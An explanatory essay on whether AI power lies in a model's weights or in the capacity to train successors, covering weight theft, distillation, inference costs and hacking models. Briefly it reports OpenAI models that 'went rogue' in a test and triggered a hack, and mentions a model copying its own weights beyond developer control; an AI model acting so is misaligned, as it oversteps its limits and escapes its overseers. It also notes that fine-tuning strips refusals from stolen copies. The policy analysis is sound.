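# Does AI power lie in a model's weights or in the capacity to train its successors?

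## Weights, training and the question in dispute

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a file of numbers, called weights, which does useful work when software runs it on suitable chips. Anyone with access to the file can copy it for next to nothing compared with what its maker spent. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much power such a copy gives its holder. One view is that power belongs to whoever has the best weights. The other is that a copy soon loses value, and that lasting power lies in the means of producing the next model: chips, data, training software and research staff. The dispute mainly concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at a given date. It affects choices such as whether a government should worry more about a stolen file or a rival's purchases of chips.

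### How developers make a frontier model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units. Each unit takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ that arrive from the layer before it and computes

*f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where *f* is a fixed function, each *w* is the strength of one connection and *b* is a constant belonging to that unit. The model learns the *w*s and the *b*s, and in discussions of security the word "weights" covers both. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that storing those of a frontier model takes terabytes. No programmer chooses the values. An algorithm compares the model's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

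Developers build a model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare. They first collect and clean data, much of it text from the internet, and then pre-train the model. During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and as it improves it picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call the computing power needed to train, test and run models "compute".

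Pre-training yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Post-training makes it usable. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks. A set of tasks with such checks is called an RL environment. Bengio and colleagues found that earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger models and more data, while recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used.

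Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during inference. A developer therefore pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves results on hard problems but uses more compute for each answer. Commercial products also add software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests and "scaffolding" that lets the model use a web browser or work through a long task.

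### What the file holds and what it leaves out

A model's weights file contains the result of training but very little information about the process. Bengio and colleagues point out that most companies that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, withhold the training code and datasets. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with code for inference but not for training.

A rarer kind of release includes more than the weights. In November 2025 the research institute Ai2 published a family of models, Olmo 3, together with the training datasets, the tools for every stage of development and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Ai2 said in a statement quoted by InfoQ (2025) that sharing only the final result "misses the crucial context needed for modifications and improvements". Ai2 was promoting its own way of publishing models, so its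 remark is not neutral, but the materials it released alongside the weights are a fair list of what the weights alone lack.

The weights also contain no record of the designs that the developer tried and dropped before settling on the final one, or of why it dropped them. That earlier work can cost far more than the final training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final run of its model V3, and said that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares this figure with an outside estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the hardware also served other models and purposes, but the smaller one greatly understates the cost of developing V3.

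The boundary is slightly blurred. Running the weights requires knowing the model's architecture, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. RAND thought that the architecture might be inferred from the structure of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them. The table lists the main ingredients.

| Ingredient | In the weights file? | Needed to run the model? | Needed to train a better one? |
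|---|---|---|---|
| Learned numbers | Yes | Yes | Useful, not essential |
| Architecture | Partly inferable | Yes | Yes, perhaps a new one |
| Inference code | No | Yes | Yes, for RL and testing |
| Training data and RL environments | No | No | Yes |
| Training code | No | No | Yes |
| Failed experiments and reasons for design choices | No | No | Not strictly, but they save repeating the work |
| Compute | No | Yes | Yes, usually far more |

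### Stock and flow

Economists distinguish a stock, an amount that exists at a moment, from a flow, an amount per period of time. A finished model is a stock, while the series of better models that a developer turns out year after year is a flow, which depends on the capacity to train successors. Someone who copies the file of a model's weights gets that model but not the capacity to train its successors.

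A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let C(t) stand for the capability of the best model in existence at time t, and suppose that somebody copies that model at time s. On that day the copy is level with the frontier. At a later time t it is behind by

C(t) − C(s),

which grows exactly as fast as the frontier moves. If progress stopped, the gap would stay at zero and the copy would keep its rank indefinitely. Progress has in fact been quick: by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' figures, better methods alone halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

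The real gap may be smaller than the formula gives, because the holder of a copy can improve it by training it further, connecting it to tools or letting it use more compute on each answer. The gap is also purely relative, so a model that others have overtaken can still do everything it could do when someone copied it.

### The two positions

The case that power lies in a model's weights rests on how much goes into producing them. RAND argued in 2024 that weights are unique in condensing the hard prerequisites of an advanced model into one object. These include training data, improvements in method and compute, which RAND put at thousands of chip-years for OpenAI's GPT-4. Reported training costs at that time were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival needs all of those inputs to reproduce the weights, but only the architecture and enough compute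 for inference to run a copy.

*Certified Safe*, a proposal for government approval of frontier models, goes further, holding that getting the weights is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* applies the reasoning to states. It argues that with training runs approaching $1 billion, and export controls meant to keep the necessary chips from adversaries, stealing a finished American model could look much more attractive than building one.

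RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to guard than the alternatives. Few people need to read the whole file, whereas many engineers must know the architecture, and one of them could memorize it and leave. Some of the attention that weights receive in security policy therefore reflects how practical it is to secure a large file, rather than how valuable the weights are.

The case for training capacity starts from the difference between having a copy of a model and being able to build new ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2024 report, accept that a stolen weights file gives its holder an immediate, usable capability. But they also stress the value of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build or run. They write that such insights are "the capacity to build frontier AI, not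 merely to use a particular instance". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the score. An adversary who had learned of it before its inventors published it would have had no new model, but could have used the technique to improve every language model it went on to train.

That argument comes with an explicit condition. A training recipe is useful only to an actor with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although an actor without them might sell it to one better equipped. The condition implies that power doesn't lie in insights alone either. The capacity view is most defensible when "capacity" means compute, data, engineers and know-how together.

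### Three questions that the dispute mixes together

Put side by side, the two RAND reports do not contradict each other. One is mainly about using a model and the other mainly about making more of them. Much of the wider argument has the same character, because "power" covers at least three different things that a copy might give:

- **Usefulness.** What can the holder do with the copy? The answer depends on the model's abilities and on how much compute the holder has for inference.
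- **Lead.** For how long is the holder ahead of others? The answer comes in months, and it depends on what everybody else has.
- **Help with a successor.** How much time or money does the copy save its holder in training a better model, compared with starting without it?

In most work, a model remains useful after a better one appears, because it can still translate contracts or write software as well as before. In a contest, its usefulness also depends on the opponent's model. If an attacker uses a copied model to look for software flaws, and the defender's newer model finds and repairs the same flaws first, the unchanged copy loses much of its use to the attacker.

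Copying a model can at best put the copier level with the owner, who still has the original, and ahead of third parties who have nothing as good. It does so only if the copied model is the owner's best. AI Frontiers, which favors the weights view, likewise argues that an adversary that wants to be at the leading edge, and not merely a quick follower, would have to steal internal models while they are new instead of waiting months for their public release.

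Someone with a copy of a model's weights could use it to help build a successor by training it further, having it do research, or training another model on its answers (distillation). None of these methods supplies the missing compute, and how far they make up for the missing data and know-how is an empirical question.

Open-weight models show that a model's usefulness, its value for building successors and the lead it gives over rivals can differ greatly. Somebody who downloads one gets a useful model and perhaps some help in building another, but no lead over anybody else who can download and run the same file. A secret training technique is nearly the opposite. It does no work by itself, but a capable developer may be able to use it to improve several generations of models. The phrase "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself" is close to correct about usefulness, at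 least for a holder with enough chips. It is wrong about building successors, because the developer that trained the model also has the code, the data, the records and the people who know why the previous attempt failed.

### The public record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. As of early December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have been confirmed since then.

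RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both companies also released models openly, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if a closely guarded model leaked.

Several security incidents in 2026 were related to weight theft but were not cases of it. In April, Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos since the day the company announced the model's limited release. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group had access to a running model. An operator can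 cut off that kind of access, but not access to a copy of the weights. In July, OpenAI said that some of its own models had gone rogue during a security test and set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, according to CNA's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). Nobody is known to have taken frontier weights in that incident.

The closest case to copying came in September, when three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned that six firms based in China had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the firms as extracting capabilities from the models. Distillation uses a model's answers, so it can copy some of the model's abilities without taking the weights file.

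The absence of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. But no one has documented a thief running a stolen frontier model, falling behind while relying on it or building a successor from it, so the evidence on what a copy is worth has to come largely from open-weight models and distillation.

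## What a copied model gives its holder at once

A customer of an AI company sends requests to a model on the company's machines. The company can record a request, refuse it, close the customer's account or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to someone who has a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. That freedom is the main argument for the view that AI power lies mostly in the weights. The holder has it from the first day, but the copy gets no updates.

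### Running a model without its developer

The filters that developers put around a model are not in the weights file, so a copy comes without them. Anthropic already varies its filters by customer. Since October 2026, it has let approved security professionals use its most capable models with weaker blocking, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse some requests. A holder can undo much of this by fine-tuning the copy, or training it further, which takes far less compute than the original training. Fine-tuning has ordinary uses too. A ministry could adapt a copy to its own files, including files it would never send to a foreign company.

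RAND concluded in 2024 that a thief who obtained a model's weights could easily abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring". It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, made the same case in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo added that a thief saves more than the reported training cost, because that figure leaves out staff and infrastructure.

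Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation surpasses it. Nevo replied that this depends on what the thief wants it for. Being surpassed matters if the worry is which country has the best models for economic progress, though even then a theft "might give an attacker years of advantage" over where the attacker would otherwise have been. Nevo was more concerned about somebody using a model "to do something terrible", and a model good enough for that is still good enough when its developer has a better one a few months later.

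The second half of the reply has held up better than the first. Whether a stolen model gives "years of advantage" depends on what the thief would have had without it, and today anybody can download an open-weight model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best of these are about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. A stolen frontier model therefore gives its holder a head start of months at hacking over someone using a free download. That lead could still grow to years if companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models.

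### Being ahead and being good enough

Nevo's answer separates two kinds of use. A relative use pays off only if the holder's model compares well with what rivals have. A fixed-level use needs a certain level of ability and nothing more. As before, C(s) is the capability of a model copied at time s. If R(t) is the capability of the best model that rivals have at time t, the value of the copy in a relative use depends on

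C(s) − R(t),

which shrinks as rivals improve. If K is the capability that a fixed-level task requires, the copy can do the task whenever

C(s) ≥ K.

The second condition does not depend on rivals' models, so improvements in those models cannot make the copy fail at the task. Few real uses fit either formula perfectly, so the table gives each use's main tendency.

| Use | Kind | What the model has to do | What makes an old copy less useful |
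|---|---|---|---|
| Selling AI services | Relative | Be better or cheaper than competing models | Competitors' newer models |
| Military competition | Mostly relative | Help one side plan, decide or build faster than the other | The opponent's newer models |
| Surveillance | Mostly fixed | Sort messages, recordings and images accurately enough | People changing how they communicate |
| Propaganda | Mostly fixed | Write convincing text in the right languages | Better detection and warier readers |
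| Some weapons work | Fixed | Supply expertise that the holder lacks | Little, until the holder has the expertise |
| Hacking | Mixed | Find and exploit flaws that still exist | Repairs to the software |

Weapons work is the clearest case of a task that requires a fixed level of ability, because the physics and chemistry of a weapon do not become harder when a company releases a better model. That level may be high, but a model only has to reach it once.

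A model can also be useful without being worth stealing. Once an open-weight model reaches the level K, a stolen copy still does the task but gives its holder nothing that a download would not. Much surveillance and propaganda probably needs less than frontier ability, so a government with those aims has good reason to want its own weights but less reason to steal secret ones. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, notes that the Chinese military already uses American open models. The fixed-level argument therefore gives the strongest reason to steal a model when only the best closed models have the ability sought. A few months of exclusive access to that ability may be enough for a dangerous project.

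### Hacking ability and Claude Mythos Preview

A software flaw stays exploitable until someone fixes it and users install the fix. How quickly a copied hacking model loses value therefore depends on defenders' work as well as on progress in AI.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows both effects. Instead of selling the model generally, the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By then, Anthropic reported, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It had also combined several flaws in Linux into an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of a machine. In May the company wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards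 strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. Someone who stole the weights would have faced even fewer obstacles.

Outside tests carry more weight here because developers have reasons to talk up their own products. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was more capable than earlier ones and significantly better at simulated multi-step attacks. In June, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

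Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which means building a working attack on a known flaw. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations published over three and a half times as many serious flaws as in an average period of 2025. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, a data-transfer program whose code experts and AI tools had already searched heavily, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

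This pattern makes a copy more attractive to an attacker than to a defender. An attacker needs working exploits, which is where the model had its clearest lead, while a defender can do a lot with a reliable list of flaws. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Defenders repaired some software quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, moved more slowly, and some asked Anthropic to send them fewer reports. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source projects and knew of repairs to 97, or 6% (relayed by Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026).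 By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of repairs to 629, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

Those percentages understate the repairs somewhat, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and had received some of the reports only recently. Other people also find the same flaws independently. The security company VulnCheck identified 18 that maintainers had repaired before hearing from Anthropic. But Anthropic's models had produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws by November, and outside firms had reviewed only about 6,400 of them, confirming 94% of those as real.

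Even after a fix is published, users remain exposed until they install it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, on Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the steep rise in newly reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

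A copy of Mythos Preview from April would therefore still have had many targets in November. But it would have been much less exclusive, because other attackers could by then use models that were nearly as capable. The holder of a hacking model appears to lose its lead over other attackers before it runs out of flaws to exploit.

### Motives for copying and the price of weights

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee wrote in little more than an hour, lists a wider range of motives. Thieves might remove a model's safeguards to use it for surveillance, weapons development or bioterrorism. Activists might publish the weights because they believe that AI should be open. Banerjee also includes the possibility that a model steals its own weights, copying them to machines where its developer cannot control it.

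Making money from a stolen model looks harder. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not profit by selling public access, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. A stolen model that its developer had not yet released might attract customers despite higher prices, but the developer could then release it. Selling access would also expose the theft, because a developer can train its model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase and then type that phrase into any service it suspects.

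The remaining commercial option is to sell the file to another government, which might pay $100 million or more. Banerjee doubts that weights would be worth that much to a buyer, for three reasons:

- If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the buyer gains little over a free download.
- The buyer could not make money from public access either.
- The weights would teach the buyer's researchers little about how to build models.

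Banerjee allows an exception to the last point. If a developer trained a model on its internal documents, the weights might contain trade secrets that a holder could extract by asking the model questions.

These are good reasons to expect a low price, and they expose a weakness in the argument from training costs. RAND and Nevo cite the hundreds of millions of dollars a developer spends to produce a model, but a buyer will pay only for that model's advantage over the best alternative, which may be worth much less. However, Banerjee's second and third reasons concern buyers who want revenue or research. They do not apply to a buyer who needs one ability that no open-weight model has, and a thief who wants to use that ability does not need a buyer.

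### Models that nobody outside can use yet

Someone who steals a model already on sale mainly gains independence from its developer, since everyone else can buy access to the same model. An unreleased model also gives the thief abilities that no other outsider has. It is likely to be newer, so rivals need longer to overtake it, and defenders cannot easily prepare for abilities they have not heard of. The Cipher Brief's article warns that American leaders might learn of a powerful internal model only after someone had stolen it and used it against their country.

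Mythos Preview shows how much the date of a theft can matter. According to the May version of Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, the company was using an early version of the model in February 2026, about two months before announcing it. Anyone holding a copy made that February would have had a head start on nearly all the organisations that later used the model to repair their software.

A developer can also release only some of a model's abilities. In September OpenAI said that it would sell its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If filters or trained refusals enforce such a limit, the weights still contain the restricted abilities, so a thief who copied them would obtain abilities that ordinary customers cannot use.

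Banerjee thinks an unreleased model is most worth stealing if it speeds up AI research, and suspects it is less valuable otherwise. Recent work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, is evidence against that suspicion. In July Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, though neither attack affected any system in use. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found more serious weaknesses, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

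The companies had told the US government, and they are withholding their methods. They have also tightened security around their most capable models and moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They see no immediate threat to the public. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies also see no "immediate and widespread threat". But until vulnerable cryptography is replaced, a model that can find such weaknesses is valuable to spies even if it does not speed up AI research.

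Part of that value would outlast the replacement. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) covers a National Security Agency notice warning that foreign adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of unlocking it later. If a bank changes its cryptography, it protects only future messages, so reading the ones somebody recorded last year is a fixed-level use that defenders can no longer take away.

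The companies have not said how much of the discovery the models made and how much their researchers contributed, so a thief with the weights might not be able to repeat it. Someone who stole the written findings might not need the weights or the chips to run them. Because two companies found weaknesses separately, a third may do the same. According to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

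## The chips needed to run a copied model

A model's weights are useless until someone runs them on chips. One copy of even a very large model needs only about one server, so a chip shortage will rarely stop a determined holder from running a stolen model. The shortage will limit how many tasks the model can work on at once, which could range from a few dozen for some holders to a million for others.

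### Fitting one copy into memory

Chips read the weights from fast memory every time the model produces a piece of text, so in practice the whole file has to fit in that memory. The space it takes is

number of parameters × bytes per parameter,

where a parameter is one learned number. At one byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2,800 gigabytes. The H200, an older AI chip from the American company NVIDIA, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights take up about 20 chips. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, cuts this to 1,400 gigabytes, or about 10 chips.

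Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a reasonable stand-in for a stolen frontier model. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts it in the same size range as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5, although outsiders can only estimate the size of closed models.

The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, according to a user's notes on Moonshot AI's download page, which is somewhat larger than the half-byte calculation gives. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a profile by a firm that studies AI chips, explains that Moonshot compressed most of the model to half a byte per parameter but left some parts at higher precision. The file therefore needs 12 H200s instead of 10. The chips also need room for a cache, which stores intermediate results for each text the model is processing. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a guide to running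 the model, uses 32 H200s.

Newer chips hold more data, so running a model takes fewer of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which develops a free program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. It needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200 chips.

Eight B300s cost a modest sum, roughly $150,000 for a year of continuous use, if each costs about $2.20 an hour, as figures in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* imply. SemiAnalysis models the cost of owning the chips, so a renter would probably pay more. But a small installation can be slow. When the cloud company Lambda ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at once, each user got about nine tokens a second. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more.

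### Why large operators get more from each chip

A model first processes the whole input at once, which mostly requires calculation. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read weights from memory again for each token. A single read can serve many users, so an operator with more simultaneous requests gets more work out of the same hardware.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the arithmetic for a model of a trillion parameters on a rack of 72 chips. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For *B* simultaneous users, the time in milliseconds to answer everybody is the larger of

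869 + 0.5*B* and 1.5*B*.

The first expression is the time spent moving data, and its fixed part comes almost entirely from reading the weights. The second is the time spent calculating. With one user, the rack produces about 1,150 tokens a second. With 870 users, it produces about 670,000, nearly 600 times as many. Beyond 870 users, calculation is the bottleneck, so adding users no longer raises the total. Real systems are slower than this idealised one, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate for a full rack to about 400,000 tokens a second after comparing it with measurements.

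Because of this economy of scale, Banerjee doubts that a state with few chips could sell access to a stolen model at OpenAI's prices.

Long inputs sharply reduce the number of tokens that chips can produce. Epoch AI estimated that all the chips of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, could together have produced 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025 with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Much of today's demand involves long inputs because it comes from agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. In the coding sessions behind Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a hardware benchmark, agents took up to 200 turns and accumulated more than 100,000 tokens.

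### From one copy to a million agents

Published measurements give a rough idea of how many chips a large workforce of agents needs. The last two columns scale up the measured results.

| Measurement | Chips | Agents at once | Chips for 1,000 agents | Chips for 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on H200s (NVIDIA) | 32 | 4 | 8,000 | 8 million |
| Kimi K3 on GB300s (NVIDIA) | 16 | 36 | about 440 | about 440,000 |
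| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s (Quilici and colleagues) | 8 | 384 | about 21 | about 21,000 |

The GB300 is a B300 sold in racks with fast connections between chips. The gap between the two Kimi rows comes partly from the chips and partly from software. Quilici and colleagues note that engineers have not focused on making Kimi K3 run well on chips of the H200's generation.

The DeepSeek row is much more favourable partly because that model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, while Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. The test conditions also differed. NVIDIA aimed for 50 tokens a second per agent, and an operator who accepts slower agents can run many more. The news site Forkast reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 91,507 agents per megawatt on GB300s at 20 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis's benchmark. At that rate, the chips alone would need only about 11 megawatts to run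 a million agents.

The Kimi figures are the better guide for a model as large as the leading closed ones, though software improvements could reduce them severalfold. Combined with SemiAnalysis's cost estimates, they imply that running one agent on GB300s costs about a dollar an hour. A thousand agents working all year would cost about $9 million, and a million would cost about $9 billion, which is many times the training costs that make weights look worth stealing.

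### Ord's argument about the value of stolen weights

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, saw early on that this running cost could change what a theft is worth. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, was responding to two developments. Leading companies were reportedly getting only modest gains from larger pre-training runs, while OpenAI's model o1 did better when it spent more compute on each answer. The argument goes as follows:

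1. Suppose training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4, and developers gain new abilities by spending 100 times as much inference on each task.
2. Stealing the weights then saves a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. That cost was falling by about four times a year as methods and chips improved.
3. The thief still has to pay for the inference.
4. For anyone using the model as widely as companies use leading models, inference makes up most of the total cost and far exceeds the training cost that the thief avoided.
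5. The value of stealing weights therefore stops rising, even while the abilities that developers get from their models keep improving.

To compare the two ways of spending compute, Ord offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

Using 100 times as much inference compute is an increase of two orders of magnitude, or two factors of ten. At 0.7 each, these count as 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so the model improves about as much as it would with 25 times as much pre-training compute. The 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1 that Ord took from earlier studies. Ord warns against relying on the rule too heavily, because extra inference helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods eventually stop improving however much compute they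 get.

The paper's appendix shows when the argument works. Leaving out constant factors, the compute that a model uses over its lifetime is

C ≈ *ND* + C(post-training) + *dNI*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of questions people ask the model and *I* the number of tokens in each answer. A thief avoids the first two terms and pays the third. If post-training is small, the share of the compute that the theft saves is

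*D* / (*D* + *dI*).

Ord's rough values for a GPT-4-level model are 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. With these values, a thief who asks 10 billion questions saves half the total compute for training and running the model. If each answer takes 100 times as many tokens, the saving drops to 1%. But a thief who asks only a million questions still saves 99%, even with the longer answers. The argument is therefore strong for a state that wants to run its economy on a stolen model, but weak for a group that wants help with one weapon.

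Ord contrasts this with a case where developers use the extra inference during training. They let a model reason at length, keep its best results and train a new model to produce such results directly. They then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, by playing 4.9 million games against itself while searching many moves ahead. Its final network had a rating of 3,055 without search, roughly the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search, far above any human.

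Somebody who copied that network would have benefited from all those games without having to run them, but would still have needed compute for the search that took the program from professional to superhuman play. Inference used during training thus makes the weights more valuable, whereas inference used on each task does not.

### Which case the evidence fits

The assumption in Ord's first step has not held. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Kimi K3 has nearly three times the trillion parameters that Ord assumed for a GPT-4-level model. Training also still uses a substantial amount of compute compared with serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half went to inference for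 its products.

Inference per task has also grown. Kimi K3 always reasons before answering. A speaker from Artificial Analysis, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, estimates that an agent takes 20 to 100 turns per task. Quilici and colleagues write that agents now account for most commercial inference.

How much compute developers need to move ability into the weights is disputed. Ord has also estimated that RL needs roughly 10,000 times more compute to match what 100 times more inference achieves. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's reply, gives two of Epoch AI's objections, that the estimate rests mainly on OpenAI charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis and that RL methods are improving. If Ord is right, developers have a reason to keep using extra inference compute to gain ability, which favours the first case.

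On balance, the evidence fits the second case better. Developers have kept using more compute to train their models, so a stolen copy of the weights probably saves its holder more now than it would have in 2024. Ord's point about cost still holds for anyone who wants to run the copy at a large scale.

### What different holders could run

Researchers usually measure a country's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match its total computing speed. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. China's total would then be about 2 million, not much more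 than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using in December 2025.

Other countries have far less. As of May 2025, Epoch AI described Germany, Japan and France as marginal in large AI clusters, though all three had long been leaders in scientific supercomputing.

The next table applies the two Kimi K3 measurements to four holders. The chip counts for the criminal group and the middle-sized state are assumptions. For OpenAI and China, the last column treats one GB300 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

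| Holder | Compute | Agents, at the H200 rate | Agents, at the GB300 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 32 chips | 4 | 72 |
| Middle-sized state | 10,000 chips | 1,250 | 22,500 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 220,000 | 1.6 million |
| All of China, end of 2025 | about 2 million H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1.8 million |

With new chips, the criminal group would spend roughly $650,000 a year. Seventy-two agents could attack many computer systems, and even four could supply expertise that the group lacks. For such a group, obtaining the weights is much harder than running them.

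The middle-sized state could give an intelligence service thousands of capable agents for about $200 million a year. It could not do the same for its economy, because 22,500 agents in a country of 50 million is only about one for every 2,200 people. A theft could matter most to a state like this, because it can afford to run a frontier model but probably not to develop one. But it could also run Kimi K3 without stealing anything, so it would gain only the difference between the two models.

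China is the only rival power that could approach the scale of a leading American company. But its chips are already running Chinese models and training new ones. A stolen American model would mostly replace those models on the same chips, so China's agents would do better work, but China would not have more of them. Many of the chips are also likely to be older or less efficient than NVIDIA's newest, so the realistic number of agents is probably below the top of the range.

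China also cannot quickly make up the shortage with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

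National totals count chips by location rather than by user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, and a holder of stolen weights could likewise rent chips abroad. Renting a few dozen would attract little attention, but 100,000 would be hard to hide, and their owner could end the rental at any time.

### Whether falling costs remove the limit

Falling inference costs could loosen this limit quickly. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the criminal group's budget would pay for 7,200 agents of the same ability after two years, up from 72.

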